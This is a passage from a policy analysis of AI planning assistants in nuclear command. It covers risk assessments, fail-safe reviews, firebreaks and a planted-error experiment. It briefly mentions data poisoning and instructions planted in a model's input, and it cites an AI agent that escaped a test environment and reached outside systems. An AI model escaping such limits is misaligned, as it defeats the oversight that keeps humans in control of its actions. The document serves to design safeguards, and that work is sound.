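Giving reviewers separate data, such as the aircraft maintenance database, is a defence against common-mode failure. But two databases often disagree for harmless reasons, such as one updating at midnight and the other at six. A reviewer who sees twenty of these mismatches a day will start to skim them. The databases may also take their figures from the same source, in which case the second is not an independent check. Perrow's theory also suggests that every new data feed adds a connection that can fail in an unexpected way.

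### Working without the assistant

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who rely on AI would lose skills and might panic if it failed. To guard against this, a staff could prepare one full briefing a month without the assistant, from the incoming reports to the final slides. This would keep officers in practice and give them a way to continue when the software was down or they suspected it was wrong. It would also be one of the few defences against epistemic capture.

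The practice can fail if the command treats the assistant as a reason to cut staff. Eight officers may be able to read sixty reports by noon, but four cannot, so a manual procedure written for eight could no longer be carried out. Commanders who believed they could switch the assistant off at any time might also rely on it more heavily, as managers relied on Challenger's second seal.

### Outside assessments

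The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard assessment before AI enters nuclear systems. Strategic Command would write it with the nuclear weapons agency and three Pentagon offices, then apply it with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. It would measure how often a model confidently presents false content when tested on data like those the staff handles. It would also test whether operators rely on the model too much when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and whether attackers could manipulate the model by corrupting its training data or planting instructions in its input.

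Such an assessment could keep out a bad assistant, but five organisations writing one standard could settle on wording vague enough for all of them to accept. Officers might also become less careful with an assistant that had passed. The Federation of American Scientists' later report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), helps explain why a general certificate would mean little. Experts at its February 2026 roundtable described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They wanted tests for each use, and tests of the officers and the software together. An assistant that had passed as a translator would then need a new assessment before it drafted options.

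The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of how well a country's nuclear systems are protected from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Because the review covers multiple organisations, reviewers might find that a regional command's assistant produces output used in a nuclear plan in Nebraska, which an assessment of either tool alone would miss. The European Leadership Network proposes that reviewers ask whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

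The Nuclear Threat Initiative concedes that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can adequately validate them. It also observes that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise and security clearances, but few people have all three. If the review took two years, the staff might no longer be using the assistant by the time it was approved.

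An article in War on the Rocks proposes setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. This would give engineers a clear target, but it would be very hard to verify by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event has a probability below p, testers need about 3/p trials without the event. Verifying a limit of one in a million would therefore take about three million trials. Engineers can estimate the risk in some hardware by combining the failure rates of its parts, but nobody knows how often a misleading summary causes an officer to make a mistake. A limit on something more common, such as the share of planted errors that reach a briefing, would be more practical for a planning staff.

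### Limits on what the software may do

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Kimball, the association's director, proposes that AI-assisted software should not select targets for nuclear war plans or find new ones after nuclear weapons have been used. It also proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of government experts. Kimball's September editorial added a proposal for independent audits.

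The ban on selecting targets is the strictest of these proposals for a planning staff. An assistant could summarise reports about mobile launchers but not rank the launchers as targets. That distinction would be difficult to maintain, because a summary that describes three launchers in its opening paragraph and seventeen in an annex has already influenced the ranking. Officers who found the ban inconvenient might let an assistant at a regional command select targets instead, since those commands also nominate nuclear targets. That use would be harder to detect than if the nuclear staff had allowed and recorded it.

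Reports and audits could help other countries judge whether a state was keeping its promises, and might expose bad practices at home. But a government is unlikely to tell its rivals which tools its nuclear planners depend on. If it gives only general assurances, the reports could create unwarranted confidence.

Kimball also wants "firebreaks", automated barriers that block certain actions until a human approves them. The European Leadership Network supports the idea, citing an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems, though it notes that the incident does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command systems. A firebreak for a planning assistant could be as simple as denying the software any account that can send messages outside the staff or change the shared database. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable report also uses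 the word for limits on changes of purpose, under which a support tool should not move into more sensitive work without new review, tests and authorisation.

Firebreaks in force direction would raise the always/never dilemma again, because a faulty one could stop a legitimate order. A faulty firebreak on a drafting tool would do much less harm, since an officer can send a wrongly blocked message by hand. Limits on what the assistant can send or change are therefore among the easiest safeguards to justify.

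### What caution could cost

Each of these measures takes time, and some could delay or prevent useful software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI could improve nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control of the weapons. It also predicts gains in planning and maintenance, and says AI could strengthen human oversight. It favours limits that states impose on themselves, since international restrictions on AI would be hard to verify. Shanahan calls for the precautionary principle in nuclear operations but sees clear value and minimal risk in many uses of AI, such as work on weapon safety. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought AI could offset human bias by providing more balanced analysis.

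The harm done by delaying an AI planning assistant depends on how many errors human staffs miss now. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 serious errors a year enter a staff's drafts and reviewers miss 30 percent of them. If an assistant would cut that share to 15 percent, each year without it lets 30 more errors reach commanders. If it would raise the share to 45 percent, each year of hasty use lets 30 more through. Nobody has measured the real figures, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can show how much harm their policy would do.

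The same gain may be possible without AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any AI proposal with changes in doctrine or organisation and with simpler technology. If a one-page checklist caught as many errors as the assistant, rejecting the assistant would sacrifice little safety. A command could also lose less from delaying deployment by first using the assistant in training, where its mistakes can do little damage.

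### A test with planted errors

One test could compare the same teams with and without an assistant. Eighty officers would form twenty teams of four. In each run, a team would have three hours to turn about sixty invented reports into a summary and three options, and an officer playing the commander would choose one. Each team would work through sixteen crises in random order, eight with the assistant and eight without it. Half the teams would handle each crisis with the assistant and half without it, so that an easy crisis would not favour either condition.

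Each team would face sixteen crises. Twelve of them, six in each condition, would contain one planted error, which might be a launcher in the wrong place, a caveat that a later report had dropped, a rumour that arrived by three routes, or an out-of-date list of aircraft. A team would count as catching the error if it corrected or flagged it before the commander chose. The other four would contain none, because otherwise a team that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

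Researchers would record five things:

| Measure | How to count it | Problem it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | Runs in which the planted error is still there when the commander chooses | Weak review |
| Spread | Options and slides that repeat a missed error | Tight coupling |
| Doubts preserved | Share of the important doubts in the reports that appear in the final paper | Information filtering |
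| Time left | Minutes between a complete set of options and the deadline | Lack of slack |
| False objections | Correct statements that the team removes or marks as wrong | Excessive distrust |

The results could conflict. An assistant might leave forty more minutes for discussion but drop a third of the doubts. The command should decide before the test how many dropped doubts it would accept in exchange for more discussion time, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure makes the assistant look better.

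The number of runs depends on how large an effect the command wants to detect. Suppose that teams without the assistant miss the planted error in 30 percent of runs, and that the assistant would reduce this to 15 percent. The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, and accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of runs needed in each group is about:

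n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by luck. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 121, so researchers should plan for about 120 runs in each group. Twenty teams, each facing six planted errors per condition, would provide 120 runs. Each officer would spend 48 hours on the test, including the crises without errors.

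The formula treats every run as independent, but some teams are better than others. Having each team work both with and without the assistant largely cancels out that difference. If instead half the teams had the assistant throughout, and results within a team had a modest correlation of 0.05, the researchers would need about 190 runs in each group. Teams that switch may carry over habits they learned with the assistant, which is one reason to randomise the order.

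Smaller effects, or effects on rarer mistakes, take far more runs to detect. A fall in the mistake rate from 30 to 25 percent would take about 1,250 runs in each group, and a fall from 2 to 1 percent about 2,300. A command can therefore use such an experiment to learn whether the assistant helps with common mistakes, but not whether it prevents the very rare one that matters most.

Adding a third set of 120 runs with a paper checklist would show whether the software was worth its complexity. Single safeguards are easier to test. Researchers could give 240 officers the same flawed paper, with a disclosure label on half the copies, to find out whether the label makes readers more careful. Each officer would count as one run and need perhaps an hour.

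### Why a few large exercises are not enough

A major command exercise involves many headquarters and takes months to prepare. If a command held four a year and used the assistant in two, it would need sixty years to reach 120 runs with the assistant and 120 without it. Results from a single year would be almost useless. Even if the assistant halved the miss rate from 30 to 15 percent, with one planted error per exercise, there would be a 61 percent chance that the two staffs with the assistant missed at least as many errors as the two without it. Planting more errors in each exercise would help only partly, because one distracted commander or one broken link can affect whether staff catch any of them.

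Large exercises involve real distances, several commands and senior officers, so they may expose connections that nobody designed, such as two headquarters citing each other's AI summaries. They can also show whether commanders gradually shorten deadlines once drafts arrive faster. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

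Small simulations are even more artificial. The officers have little at stake, the reports are invented, and nobody's promotion depends on agreeing with the person who plays the commander. Participants who expect planted errors will look harder than they would in their normal work, which could hide the complacency that the researchers want to find. The simulations are therefore better for comparing two ways of working than for estimating how many errors a real staff misses. A command could use them to choose a procedure, then try it in a large exercise and watch for surprises.

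### Why staffs may not learn

Secrecy limits who can take part in the research. A realistic test needs documents like those nuclear staff use, but most people who understand language models have no clearance to see them. The first tests can avoid this problem by using invented reports. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable report predicts that many nuclear uses will be specialised, classified or cut off from outside networks, and suggests that the government may need new ways for operators, evaluators, developers and national laboratories to work together securely. Perry World House notes that AI standards and testing practices are already partly public because the technology has commercial origins, so governments could refer to them without revealing a secret programme.

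Sagan found that blame discouraged people in the nuclear forces from reporting near misses, and a rule requiring staff to label AI-written text could make this worse. An officer who pasted in a model's paragraph without labelling it, and later found a mistake in it, would have to admit breaking the rule in order to report the mistake. If breaking the rule carries a penalty, the officer may never report it. The roundtable report recommends incident reporting, but the system would probably need to protect people who promptly report their own honest errors.

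Even when people report everything, serious events are too rare to learn much from. A staff that had used an assistant in 50 tense situations without a serious error could conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate of serious errors was below about 6 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they can create as many as they need.

Model updates cause a different problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. If suppliers replace their models every few months, a version may be withdrawn before a six-month test of it ends. Perry World House argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI changes, and that they absorb it slowly enough for an agreement reached now to remain useful for years. That argument is more convincing for procedural rules, such as keeping source records, than for test results.

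A command could keep using one version of the assistant, but it would then miss the supplier's later fixes. It could instead run each new version through the sixteen test crises several hundred times overnight, without officers, and count how often the drafts repeated the planted errors or left out a doubt. A clear change would be a reason to repeat the test with officers. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that the test need not be repeated, because a new version might make as many mistakes but present them more persuasively.
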